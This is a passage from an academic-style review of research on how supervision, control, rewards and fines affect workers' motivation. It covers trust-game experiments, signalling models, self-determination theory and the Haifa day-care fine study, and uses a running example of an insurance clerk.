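Agents in these experiments cannot choose their principal, whereas employees can look for another job. Riener and Wiederhold argue that control-averse people are unlikely to apply to a firm known for strict supervision, and more likely to resign if they discover the supervision after joining. This is plausible, but they give it as a reason to distrust workplace data and do not test it. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer deliberately ruled out self-selection, because people who choose to work from home may differ from those who don't.

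If people chose employers only for money, control-averse people would instead choose controlling employers and opportunists would choose trusting ones. With a minimum of 5, Falk and Kosfeld's control-averse agents kept about 88 of their 120 points when free and 110 under control. The opportunists, who gave more under control, kept about 115 when free and 110 under control. The higher the minimum a controlling employer sets, the more an opportunist gains by choosing a trusting one.

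Whether a control-averse agent leaves a controlling employer depends on why he was generous. If he enjoys repaying trust, he will prefer an employer who doesn't control him, even though he ends up with less money. If he gives because trust makes him feel obliged, he may be relieved to be controlled, since the employer's distrust gives him an excuse to keep the extra 22 points. A firm that relies on trust could therefore attract willing workers, but it will also attract people who want to exploit it.

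If control-averse people do leave, control will look better than it is. Suppose a firm had Falk and Kosfeld's mix of agents, imposed a minimum of 5 and lost everyone who reacted badly. Among those who stayed, the average gift would be about 15.6 points with the rule and 12.6 without it. The firm would correctly conclude that dropping the rule would now lower performance, but it couldn't tell from its current staff that the original group had given an average of 25.1 without the rule.

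## Control as a signal of what the controller believes

An agent can give less under control even if he isn't offended by it. If the insurance manager knows something that the clerk doesn't, her decision to supervise him is evidence of what she knows, and a rational clerk will take it into account. He may conclude that he is worse at assessing claims than he had thought, or that most of his colleagues cut corners. Economists have built several models of such inferences, which differ in what the agent learns and therefore in when control should backfire.

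### What the principal knows about the agent

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) model a principal who knows a fact, β, that affects how much the agent gets out of working, such as his ability or the difficulty of the task. The agent has only a rough impression of β, perhaps from his first weeks in the job. The principal chooses a policy p, such as a bonus or a degree of surveillance, and the agent then chooses his effort e. Since he knows that her choice depended on β, he uses p to improve his estimate of it, β̂.

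Let U be the principal's payoff. At her best policy, a slightly higher p brings her no further expected gain:

E[ ∂U/∂p + (∂U/∂e)(∂e/∂p) + (∂U/∂e)(∂e/∂β̂)(∂β̂/∂p) ] = 0

The first term is the direct effect of the policy on the principal's payoff, such as the cost of a bonus. The second is the value of the extra effort the policy produces if the agent's beliefs stay the same. Standard agency theory includes both. The third is the effect of the agent's inference from the policy, which changes his beliefs, and therefore his effort and her payoff. Frey and Jegen assumed that control could lower the benefit an agent gets from performing well. This model derives the loss from the agent's inference, so it can also show when there should be no loss.

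A policy can depend on β because of what Bénabou and Tirole call the trust effect. Suppose the principal knows that the work is unpleasant. This doesn't change what a finished job is worth to her, but she worries that the agent already suspects it and won't try without a bonus. She therefore offers one, and he takes it as a sign that the work is unpleasant. The effect requires her to be unsure what he already thinks. If she could predict his response exactly, her best policy would be the same whatever she knew, and he would learn nothing from it.

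The bonus still raises effort in the short run. A principal would never pay a larger bonus if a smaller one produced as much work, so among the bonuses principals offer, larger ones must produce more work. The damage comes after the bonus ends, because the agent still thinks badly of the task.

Threats work similarly. A parent who threatens a harsh punishment for smoking reveals that she expects her child to find it tempting. If the child can tell when she is able to catch him, the threat deters him only at those times. The rest of the time, he still believes because of the threat that smoking must be attractive, so he is more tempted than he would have been without it. An employer whose monitoring has obvious gaps may face the same problem.

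In the model, principals offer the strongest incentives to the people they expect to be hardest to motivate. An observer who compares workers may therefore find that strong incentives go with poor performance, and wrongly conclude that the incentives caused it. Someone comparing closely and loosely supervised staff could make the same mistake.

### When supervision is bad news

A policy can also depend on β because it is more profitable with some agents than with others, even if nobody's effort changes. Bénabou and Tirole call this the profitability effect, and supervision is one of their examples. Suppose the clerk develops a new way of handling claims, which is worth 100 to the manager if it succeeds. She knows the probability of success, θ, and he doesn't. She can let him go ahead alone, or spend 10 on supervising him and halve the chance of failure. Supervision then gains her 50(1 − θ),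 which exceeds its cost only if θ is below 0.8. If she supervises him, the clerk can infer that she puts his chance of success below 80 percent.

That inference may discourage him from trying. If θ is 0.75 and he does the work either way, the manager can expect 77.5 from a supervised project and 75 from an unsupervised one. If supervision makes him even 4 percent less likely to do the work, she earns more by not supervising him. Bénabou and Tirole show that a principal in this position chooses not to supervise some agents whom she would supervise if they knew their own ability.

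The trust effect works in the opposite direction. A manager who fears that a weak clerk has noticed his own weakness might give him freedom just to raise his confidence. If managers did this often enough, freedom would no longer show that the manager thinks well of the clerk. To guarantee that freedom is good news, the model needs a further assumption that limits how much the clerk can learn from his own impressions.

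Whether an intervention crowds motivation out or in depends on when the principal finds it more attractive to use (the sorting condition). Crowding out requires her to find it more attractive when the agent is weak or the task is unappealing. If she finds it more attractive when the agent is able or the task is appealing, it should encourage the agent. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a manager who moves from a fixed salary to performance pay when promoted to run a new division. Because the new pay scheme comes with greater responsibility, the manager reads it as a sign of confidence. A company that closely reviewed only the trainees it hoped to promote might get the same effect from monitoring.

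This explanation assumes that the principal knows something the agent doesn't. Bénabou and Tirole think this may be why hidden costs are less controversial in schools than in workplaces. Children know little about their own abilities. Workers with the same job description, however, usually have the same contract, and much of it reflects things they already know.

The model can't explain the results of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. Their agents knew exactly what each point cost them and what it was worth to the principal, so they had nothing to learn about the task or their own ability, though they could learn something about other people.

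### What the principal knows about everyone else

Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm*, divides agents into three types. Selfish agents care only about their own payoff, and fair agents also care about the principal's. Conformists are unsure how to behave, and they act fairly only if they believe that fair agents outnumber selfish ones. The principal has a better idea of how many agents are fair because she has employed people before. If she controls her agents, conformists conclude that she has met mostly selfish ones, and they behave selfishly too.

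Let k be the share of conformists among all agents, and f the share of fair agents among the rest. Let S and F be what the principal earns from selfish and fair behaviour, with a subscript C for control and T for trust. If conformists take trust as good news and control as bad news, her gain from trusting is:

k(F_T − S_C) − (1 − k)L, where L = (1 − f)(S_C − S_T) + f(F_C − F_T)

The first part is what she gains from conformists. The second is what she loses on everyone else by giving up control. Trust pays if k is greater than:

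k* = L / (L + F_T − S_C)

Suppose a selfish agent yields 20 under control and nothing under trust, while a fair agent yields 60 either way. If the manager could see each clerk's type, she would never gain by trusting anyone. But she also has to consider the conformists. If she has found that 80 percent of the other agents are fair, L is 4 and trust pays once conformists make up more than 9 percent of the total. If she has found that only 30 percent are fair, L is 14 and the threshold is 26 percent. With 20 percent conformists, her expected earnings are:

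| Fair agents among non-conformists | Control | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45.6 | 50.4 |
| 30% | 29.6 | 26.4 |

When the share of conformists is between 9 and 26 percent, the optimistic manager trusts and the pessimistic one controls, so conformists can correctly infer the manager's belief from the choice. Below 9 percent, even the optimist controls, because there are too few conformists to win over. Above 26 percent, the pessimist would also want to trust to look like an optimist, so conformists could no longer tell the two apart.

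An optimist can restore her credibility by giving a pay rise along with the freedom. With 30 percent conformists, the optimist gains 9.2 by trusting, and the pessimist would gain 2.2 by imitating her. A pay rise that costs between those two amounts would deter the pessimist but not the optimist. Sliwka derives a similar range for an employer who raises the fixed wage instead of introducing a piece rate.

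If conformists start out expecting most people to be fair, another outcome is possible, in which every principal controls regardless of what she has seen. Conformists then learn nothing from being controlled, so they keep their good opinion of others and act fairly. In the example with 20 percent conformists, the optimistic manager would earn 53.6 in this outcome, more than she could earn by trusting. In this model, control therefore does harm only when some principals choose not to control.

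Control can even improve conformists' behaviour if they copy their own colleagues rather than people in general. Suppose 30 percent of the other agents are fair and the rest selfish, and strict supervision drives out selfish agents but no fair ones. Once fewer than 43 percent of the selfish agents remain, the fair ones outnumber them, and the conformists begin to behave fairly too.

Sliwka applies the model to Falk and Kosfeld's game. A fair agent who dislikes inequality might give 40 points, which splits the money equally, and a low minimum wouldn't change that. Many agents in the experiment chose 40. A conformist would give 40 when free to choose but only the minimum when controlled, so the average gift could fall. The principals in the experiment had no experience with earlier agents, but the result also holds if principals and agents have different hunches of equal quality.

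The model fits the experiment's numbers less well. With a minimum of 5, a principal who imposes control gets 10 points from a selfish agent and 80 from a fair one. By the formula for k*, even a principal who expected no fair agents would gain from leaving people free if more than 12.5 percent were conformists. But 64 percent of Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave less under this minimum than when left free. If they were all conformists and everyone knew it, no principal would have imposed the minimum, and leaving agents free would have revealed nothing about a principal's beliefs. The model can explain the result if people badly underestimate how many conformists there are. About a quarter of the principals imposed the minimum, so some of them may have made this mistake.

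### Whether the principal is worth impressing

An agent may also learn from control what the principal is like. In *Pride and prejudice* (2008), Ellingsen and Johannesson assume that people want others to think well of them, and care more about some people's esteem than others'. In their model, control lowers morale because the agent concludes that the principal is "not worth impressing". Their working paper gives the example of a generous person who takes more pride in being thought generous if he believes the people watching are generous too.

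Von Siemens (2011), in *Intention-Based Reciprocity and the Hidden Costs of Control*, explains how leaving an agent free leads to larger gifts. A principal who does not control the agent shows that she is likely to be altruistic, so he values her good opinion more. He can earn it only by giving more than a selfish person would give to look altruistic. If she controls him, he values her opinion less and has less reason to give that much.

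Sliwka doubts that esteem can explain Falk and Kosfeld's results, because their subjects were anonymous. This objection isn't decisive, since an agent might care what a stranger thinks of whoever sent the money. But anonymity also weakens the simpler explanation that agents felt personally distrusted, because a principal who knew nothing about her partner could distrust only people in general. Sliwka argues that this general distrust fits the conformist model better.

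### Kindness when the principal cannot tell people apart

Reciprocity does not easily explain why control-averse agents give more when they are free, though it seems the obvious explanation. They give so much that they end up with less money than they would under control. A principal who expects this knowingly makes them poorer by leaving them free, so it is hard to see why they would consider her choice kind and reward her for it.

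Von Siemens solves the puzzle by assuming that the principal doesn't know which agents are selfish. Freedom is kind to a selfish agent, who takes advantage of it, and unkind to a reciprocator, who ends up giving more. Since she can't tell them apart, an agent judges her by the average. The model scores freedom as +½ towards a selfish agent and −½ towards a reciprocator, so if a share λ of agents are reciprocators, its average kindness is:

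(1 − λ)/2 − λ/2 = ½ − λ

Leaving people free is therefore kind only if fewer than half of them are reciprocators, because trust counts as kind when most people will exploit it. If 30 percent are reciprocators, the score is +0.2, and those who care enough about reciprocity respond with high effort.

This doesn't fit Falk and Kosfeld's smallest minimum, where most agents were control-averse, but it could fit the experiment by Burdin and colleagues in Massachusetts, where fewer than half were. The cut-off also depends on how people judge kindness. Von Siemens considers an alternative in which they compare how much money agents keep on average when free and when controlled. If selfish agents give nothing when free, reciprocators give 32 and both give 5 under control, each selfish agent keeps 5 more points when free and each reciprocator keeps 27 fewer. Leaving agents free would then be kind only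 if fewer than 16 percent were reciprocators.

In this model the agent responds to how kind the principal's choice was, given what she could have known. He learns nothing from the choice, and her character is irrelevant. A clerk who has worked at the company for twenty years already knows his own ability, his colleagues' habits and what his manager is like. If control does harm by revealing such things, a new rule should barely affect him. But if he responds to kindness, as in this model, the rule should bother him as much as it would a newcomer.

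### An experiment with informed principals

In *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?*, Danilov and Sliwka (2013) tested whether agents respond to what a principal knows. The agent chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance that a project would succeed and earn the principal 12 euros. Effort cost the agent money at an increasing rate, with an effort of 60 costing 3 euros. The principal could offer a fixed wage of 5 euros or a bonus of 5 euros paid only if the project succeeded. A selfish agent would choose an effort of 0 under the fixed wage and 30 under the bonus. Each agent chose an effort for both contracts before learning which one he had.

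In one version, the principals first saw what ten agents had done in an earlier session. The agents knew this but didn't see those results. Each version had 30 agents, and the payoffs were the same in both.

| | Uninformed principal | Informed principal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 35.4 | 52.9 |
| Bonus | 42.6 | 48.6 |

Average effort for the fixed wage was almost 50 percent higher when the principal was informed (p = 0.017 in a one-sided test). The change in effort for the bonus was not significant. The share of agents who gave almost nothing for the fixed wage stayed at 20 percent. But nearly a third of agents chose an effort between 3 and 34 when the principal was uninformed, and none did when she was informed. That is roughly what we would expect if conformists had changed their behaviour and selfish agents had not.

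The result is harder to explain by kindness alone. In von Siemens's model, trust is kind because the principal expects most people to exploit it. If she has seen others work hard for a fixed wage, she takes less of a risk by offering one, so agents should if anything feel less grateful, but they worked harder.

Even with this signal, trusting the agent was less profitable than offering a bonus. An informed principal would have earned 7.34 euros on average with the fixed wage, compared with 9.40 with the bonus. Only 6 percent of informed principals offered the fixed wage, mainly because the agents they had seen were fairly selfish.

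Danilov and Sliwka then tested both steps of the explanation. New subjects, paid for accuracy, estimated what an informed principal had seen. They guessed that average effort under the fixed wage was 62 if she had chosen that contract and 49 if she had chosen the bonus. In another experiment, agents directly saw the choices of selected earlier agents. Those who saw cooperative choices gave 37.4 under the fixed wage, and those who saw selfish ones gave 27.6. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055, again one-sided).

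They also made the bonus less attractive by charging the principal 2 euros to use it. A principal who paid the charge had presumably seen a good deal of shirking, so agents should now take the bonus as a sign that shirking was common. Under the bonus, effort was lower with informed principals than with uninformed ones (35.0 compared with 46.9), but under the fixed wage it was still higher (41.8 compared with 28.5). This counts against the idea that agents work harder just because an informed principal can compare them with others, since that should have raised effort under both contracts.

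The evidence is weaker for Falk and Kosfeld's game with a minimum of 10. With uninformed principals, agents gave 24.7 points when left free and 22.2 when controlled. With informed principals, they gave 20.8 and 16.2. Only the second gap was statistically significant, but it was just 2 points wider than the first, and with about 30 agents in each version, the experiment can't show whether information made control more harmful. Danilov and Sliwka suggest that a principal who gives up such a weak restriction reveals little, while imposing it implies that the principal has seen people give less than 10.

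### Third parties, general rules and secret control

The models lead to different predictions when someone other than the principal imposes control, or when it applies to everyone:

| Model | A third party imposes control | The principal controls everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Bénabou and Tirole | Hidden cost if the third party knows more about the agent or the task | Agents may learn about the task, but less about themselves |
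| Sliwka | Hidden cost if the third party knows how others behave and has something to lose | Full hidden cost, unless all principals do the same |
| Ellingsen and Johannesson | Little or none, as the principal has revealed nothing about herself | Full hidden cost |
| Von Siemens | None, as the principal has been neither kind nor unkind | Full hidden cost |

In Falk and Kosfeld's version with an outside-imposed minimum, nobody made a choice that agents could learn from, so the high gifts there are compatible with all four models. Burdin and colleagues ran a third-party experiment in which hardly anyone gave less under control. They take their results as better support for reciprocity than for conformism, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In Sliwka's model, trust is convincing because the principal could lose money by it. The third party had no special knowledge and received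 a fixed fee, so she had no money at risk and conformists should have learned nothing from her choice. A better test would use a third party who had seen how earlier agents behaved and who earned more when the agent gave more.

If the insurance company's clerks worry about their own ability, a rule from head office that covers all of them should do less damage than a manager's decision to supervise one. If they are conformists, the rule could do more damage, because head office sees everyone's figures and the clerks may conclude that it has found widespread shirking. An explanation might help in the second case. If the law requires the rule and the company makes this clear, the clerks have no reason to think worse of each other.

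An agent can't draw these inferences from control he doesn't know about. Secret monitoring doesn't deter poor work, though. It only lets the principal detect and correct it. A secret minimum would still discipline opportunists, and the company would keep the goodwill of the other clerks, at least until someone told them. A clerk who always does 32 checks would never notice that the system won't accept fewer than five, while one who tried to do none would run into the limit at once. But secret control would also make it harder for the company to benefit from trusting people, because clerks who know that their employer is willing to control them secretly have little reason to read the absence of visible rules as trust.

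## Oversight that controls and oversight that informs

A supervisor can make someone enjoy a task less just by making him feel pressured, even if he learns nothing from her supervision about his ability, his colleagues or her opinion of him. This idea comes from cognitive evaluation theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in 1980 and later made part of self-determination theory, a broader account of motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, trace intrinsic motivation to two psychological needs, autonomy (the sense that one's actions are one's own) and competence (the sense of being good at something).

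A reward, a deadline or an inspection can affect both needs. In the theory's terms, it is "controlling" if a person experiences it mainly as pressure, which makes him feel less autonomous and lowers his interest in the task. It is "informational" if he takes it mainly as a sign that he is doing well, which raises his interest.

Most oversight both controls and informs. Suppose the insurance manager goes through five of the clerk's files with him every Friday. He may feel that she is checking up on him, and may also learn that he is good at spotting forged receipts. Since either effect could be stronger, the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. The most useful experiments therefore keep the oversight the same and vary only its wording or its stated purpose.

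### Measuring interest after the pressure has gone

Deci's first experiment, in 1971, used a three-dimensional puzzle called SOMA. He offered some college students a dollar for each of four puzzles they completed within a time limit, and offered others nothing. He then measured how long the students kept working on the puzzles in a free period, when they could earn no more money. Payment reduced the paid students' interest relative to the others'. Time spent on a task in such a period, called the free-choice measure, became the standard test of intrinsic motivation. Effort during the paid period is a poor test because students may be working for the money, for fun or for both.

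The loss here appears after the pressure has ended, whereas agents in Falk and Kosfeld's game gave less while the minimum was in force. An office that supervised its clerks every minute might never notice this loss, but a company whose clerks work alone at home would depend on whatever interest in the work they had left.

The measure can also reflect anxiety instead of interest. *Cognitive Evaluation Theory, Part II*, Mackenzie's summary of a chapter by Deci and Ryan, describes a 1985 experiment with anagrams. The people who kept going longest had low self-esteem and had just received humiliating feedback, so they were probably trying to restore their pride. Asking people how much they enjoyed the task helps to separate the two motives, but their answers match their behaviour only loosely. Deci and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.35 across 17 studies that reported both.

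### The reason for watching

In *Turning play into work* (1975), Mark Lepper and David Greene gave 80 children aged four and five a new activity to try, one child at a time. Some expected to earn a chance to play with very attractive toys, while others received this reward unexpectedly. The researchers also told some of the children in each group that a television camera would monitor them. Both the expected reward and the camera reduced the children's later interest in the activity. Since the camera prevented nothing and carried no penalty, monitoring alone can apparently reduce interest.

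In a 1993 study, Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson varied the reason people were watched. As Mackenzie summarises it, people felt less autonomous and lost interest if they believed the observer was there to evaluate them and enforce rules. A merely curious observer did not have this effect, but unexplained surveillance did, because people usually assumed it was meant to control them.

An employer who installs a camera and says nothing about it should therefore expect to lose as much voluntary cooperation as one who announces an inspection. Employers usually monitor people to evaluate them or enforce rules, so they can't honestly claim to be monitoring out of curiosity. But they could use the results to help people improve, and Raveendhran and Fast (2021) suggest that employees accept tracking more readily when they experience it as feedback.

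An evaluation may do some harm even when the result is good. Deci and colleagues discuss a 1984 experiment by Judith Harackiewicz and others that compared three groups, all of whom heard that they had done well. People who received a reward for their performance were more interested afterwards than people who had only been told to expect an evaluation, but no more interested than people who were praised without being told to expect one. Deci and colleagues conclude that the reward had added nothing and that expecting an evaluation had reduced interest.

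### The same message in different words

Praise can be controlling too. In one experiment, Ryan told some people "Excellent, you should keep up the good work", while others learned only that their scores were well above average. In another, the experimenter told some people that he would be able to use their data if they kept doing so well. In all four studies that made this kind of comparison, controlling praise left people less interested than informational praise did. Compared with no feedback, which three of the studies also tested, informational praise raised interest and controlling praise lowered it. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that the manager could undo much of the good of her Friday review by telling people that they "should" keep up the good work.

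The effect of a restriction can also depend on its wording. Mackenzie describes a 1984 study in which seven- and eight-year-olds had to keep their materials tidy while they painted. Adults gave some children the rule in controlling language. With others, they avoided such language, gave a reason for the rule and acknowledged that the children might not feel like being neat. The second version left children more interested in painting than the first did, and about as interested as children who had no rule.

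Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether controlling supervisors make people lose interest or whether uninterested people attract more control. Two 1981 studies partly avoided this problem by asking teachers, before they met their new classes, how they would handle various classroom situations. Pupils of the more controlling teachers were less curious and preferred easier assignments, and most of the difference had appeared within two months. However, the researchers did not assign teachers to a style, so controlling teachers may have differed in other ways.

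### Rewards and praise in 128 experiments

Psychologists have studied rewards far more than surveillance. The 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues combined 128 experiments on tasks that people found at least fairly interesting. It expressed each effect as the difference between the average rewarded and unrewarded person, in standard deviations. The averages below are from before the researchers removed any outliers.

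| Type of reward | Free-choice behaviour | Self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| Unexpected reward | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Reward that does not require doing the task | −0.14 | +0.21 |
| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward for completing the task | −0.36 | −0.03 |
| Reward for doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.01 |

If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spent less free time on the task than about 66 percent of unrewarded people. Unexpected rewards and rewards that didn't require doing the task had no statistically significant effect, and in those cases people have no reason to feel controlled by the reward. A fixed salary is closest to the second case, so the theory doesn't imply that paying people spoils their work.

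People's self-reported interest changed much less than their behaviour. The effect of rewards for completing a task became significant on this measure (−0.17) only after the researchers removed two outliers.

Rewards for doing well are likely to both control people, who have to meet a standard, and inform them, because meeting it shows competence. The worst results came from seven studies in which people received less than the full reward. Their free-choice behaviour was 0.80 standard deviations below that of people who received neither a reward nor feedback. Learning that they had done badly may have caused much of this drop. In three studies where both groups were told they had done badly, the reward itself made almost no difference.

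Rewards reduced free-choice behaviour more in children than in college students, and praise increased it only in the students. The reduction in children was at least as large more than a week later as it was immediately after the reward.

### The dispute over the averages

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce published a meta-analysis that found no overall effect of rewards on free-choice behaviour, and called for psychologists to abandon cognitive evaluation theory. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended this result and argued that rewards do harm only in a narrow set of easily avoided conditions. Eisenberger and Cameron (1996), in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, made a similar case. They thought rewards unrelated to the quality of people's work teach people that they can't control what they receive, and that the resulting helplessness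 could look like a loss of interest.

Deci and colleagues replied that the critics had averaged interesting tasks with dull ones, used unsuitable comparison groups, misclassified some experiments and left out nearly 20 percent of the studies as outliers. The dull tasks explain little of the disagreement, because when Deci and colleagues added them to their own data, the average effect of tangible rewards on free-choice behaviour moved only from −0.34 to −0.30.

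Their stronger reply to the helplessness explanation was that rewards that don't depend on the task should make people feel most helpless, yet these rewards did little or no harm. A 1980 experiment with anagrams also found the opposite of what helplessness would predict: people who thought success was a matter of luck became more interested after a reward, while those who thought it depended on ability became less interested.

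The two sides differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Both found that expected tangible rewards reduced free-choice behaviour (by 0.36 in one analysis and 0.25 in the other) and that praise increased it. They disagreed mainly about rewards for doing well. Deci and colleagues found that these rewards reduced free-choice behaviour by 0.28, while the critics found a smaller, non-significant reduction and an increase in self-reported interest.

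The argument continued for several years without being settled. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999), Deci, Koestner and Ryan accepted one new finding from the critics, that people who expected to be evaluated against high standards were less interested if they received no reward than if they received one. This matters more for oversight than the average effect of rewards does, because many inspections hold people to high standards and offer nothing for meeting them. When Cameron cited another meta-analysis from her group, Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) that it appeared to repeat the errors of the previous three.

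The experiments in the 1999 analysis date from before psychologists commonly preregistered their studies, so some researchers may have emphasised whichever measure gave the clearer result. Deci and colleagues included 20 studies from unpublished dissertations. These gave similar results to the published studies, so it is less likely that the whole effect comes from journals rejecting null results.

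It is also unclear how far the findings extend. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013), almost all the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, and most of the participants were children. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which rewards caused no loss on average.

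### Less interest, but not always less work

A manager may care more about how well people work than about whether they enjoy it. *Is self-determination good for your effectiveness?* describes three findings that seem incompatible: incentives improve performance, intrinsic motivation improves performance, and incentives reduce intrinsic motivation. All three can be true if the direct gain in performance from an incentive is larger than the loss from lower intrinsic motivation. Frey and Jegen's model has the same balance of effects.

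*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined four decades of research and found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of performance, while incentives better predicted its quantity. These are mostly correlations, and people may enjoy tasks because they are good at them. But experiments on creativity suggest a similar pattern. In a 1979 study that Mackenzie describes, students who expected an assessment made less creative collages than students who did not.

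If the insurance manager judges supervision by the number of finished claims, it may look better than it is. Any loss is more likely to appear in how carefully the clerk thinks about an unusual claim, which is harder to measure.

### Whether people misread their own motives

Lepper and Greene explained their results differently. With Richard Nisbett, they had argued in 1973 that people work out their own motives much as an outsider would, by looking at what they did and in what circumstances. A child who draws for a prize has two possible reasons, the prize and the fun of it. If she decides that she drew mostly for the prize, she will conclude that she doesn't much like drawing. They called this the overjustification effect. A camera could have the same effect if a child decides that she is playing only because an adult is watching.

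Young children don't seem to reason like this, yet they lose interest too. Lepper and other colleagues later suggested that children instead learn from experience, as a rough rule, that an activity is probably unpleasant if an adult makes them do it before they can go out to play. This closely resembles Bénabou and Tirole's trust effect, in which an agent takes a bonus as a sign that the work is unattractive.

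Under the overjustification account, an obvious link between the task and the reward is enough to reduce interest. Under cognitive evaluation theory, it also matters how pressured people feel, so the way someone gives the reward should make a difference. A 1983 experiment by Ryan and others found that people who received a reward in a controlling way were less interested than those who received the same reward in an informational way. The difference was large (0.70 standard deviations), but each group had only 16 people and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Deci and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not yet tested whether a loss of felt autonomy explains the effect of rewards.

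### Pressure without a message

Feeling pressured can do harm even when no principal has revealed a belief. Mackenzie describes a 1985 study in which researchers used mirrors or video cameras to make people conscious of how they appeared to others. This reduced their intrinsic motivation, even though a mirror doesn't convey anyone's opinion of them. In Ryan's 1982 experiments, people lost interest in a puzzle after hearing that it reflected creative intelligence, although they received the same positive feedback as everyone else. They probably felt they had to do well to keep their self-respect.

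Enzle and Anderson's results are less decisive, because someone who watches to enforce rules may also reveal that she expects people to break them. A cleaner test would choose whom she watches by a random draw that everyone knows about. People could not then take being watched as a sign of what she expected of them, so signalling models would predict no loss, while cognitive evaluation theory would predict the same loss as before.

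If the insurance company's clerks mind the pressure itself, telling them that the law requires the supervision will help only if it makes the supervision feel less like pressure.

### Dull work and rules that people make their own

Cognitive evaluation theory covers only tasks that people already find interesting. In eleven experiments that compared interesting and dull tasks using the free-choice measure, rewards reduced interest in the interesting tasks by 0.68 standard deviations but did not significantly change interest in the dull ones. The theory therefore can't explain the results of Falk and Kosfeld's game, which gave agents no task to enjoy.

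Deci and Ryan explain how people can do dull work autonomously through internalisation, the process by which people come to accept a rule as their own. The clerk might compare each form with the original documents only to avoid trouble, or because he would feel guilty if he didn't. But if he does it because he thinks the claimants deserve that care, he is acting autonomously.

Vansteenkiste, Lens and Deci cite experiments and field studies in which supporting people's autonomy strengthened this kind of motivation, while controlling conditions weakened it and made people act more from pressure. As in the painting study, such support can involve giving a reason for the rule, acknowledging that it may be unwelcome, and avoiding pressuring language. But that study measured whether children still enjoyed painting, not whether they had come to care about tidiness, and a mild rule for seven-year-olds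 is quite different from an audit.

A clerk who checks claims out of guilt has absorbed the rule without accepting it. His manager no longer needs to pressure him because he pressures himself. Ryan's experiments suggest that this self-imposed pressure reduces interest much as outside pressure does. If a company makes careful checking a test of personal worth, its clerks may therefore keep checking carefully but lose interest in the work.

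Rules can also help people who don't know where to start. In *More Direction but Less Freedom?*, Mutter, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments in which 1,176 participants did an open-ended writing activity with or without task rules. The rules restricted the writers' freedom but also gave them a stronger sense of direction, which was associated with more enjoyment.

Small choices may restore some of the lost freedom. *The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* (2008), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found that offering choices increased intrinsic motivation and performance. The effect on motivation was larger when the choices did not affect the substance of the task. The insurance manager could keep her five compulsory checks and let the clerk decide when to do them.

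## Fines and penalties that weaken voluntary cooperation

Unlike a compulsory minimum, a fine lets the clerk do less if he pays. Suppose the insurance manager charges her clerks 10 euros for each file they finish late. A clerk who used to apologise for lateness may now treat it as something he has paid for. Another may take the fine as a hostile act, see the manager as an opponent and stop doing her favours. A higher fine would deter the first clerk, but it might further antagonise the second.

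### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence that a fine can make people treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted how often parents collected their children late. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents hadn't come. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness.

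After four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The money went to the owner of the centre, not to the teacher who stayed behind. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation. The average number of late pick-ups per centre each week was:

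| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First weeks of the fine (5–8) | Rest of the fine (9–16) | After the fine (17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

At the six day-care centres that fined parents for late pick-ups, lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Based on the centres' total enrolment of 202 children, the share of late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 percent to 11 percent, so most parents still came on time.

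Gneezy and Rustichini show that even entirely selfish parents could have behaved like this. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they came late too often, and a strict owner might have excluded their child. The small fine suggested that the owner would do nothing worse. Parents who valued the extra time at more than 10 shekels then had no reason to hurry. Dropping the fine didn't make the owner seem any stricter, so these parents kept coming late.

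Their other explanation is that parents may have felt a duty not to take advantage of a teacher who was generous enough to wait. Once waiting had a price, parents could buy as much of it as they liked. This explains why lateness increased, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed. For that, the researchers need a further social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concluded that they couldn't rule out either explanation.

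The weekly figures slightly support the selfish explanation. In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late pick-ups, fewer than before. The average rose to 17.2 by the fourth week, as it would if parents were gradually testing what the owner would tolerate. But new norms may also take a few weeks to spread.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2005) doubted the data in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*. He objected, in passages quoted by the economics website Econlib, that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he couldn't get permission to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, then repeated the experiment in ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again under the same fine, and this time it rose further after the fine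 ended.

In the second study, which also recorded each family's behaviour, lateness increased most among families who had already been late most often. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, by contrast, the losses came from the people who had been most generous when they were not controlled. The fine therefore doesn't seem to have increased lateness mainly by making the most conscientious parents less conscientious. The families who changed most may have been those who had most feared a harsher penalty or had most use for the extra time.

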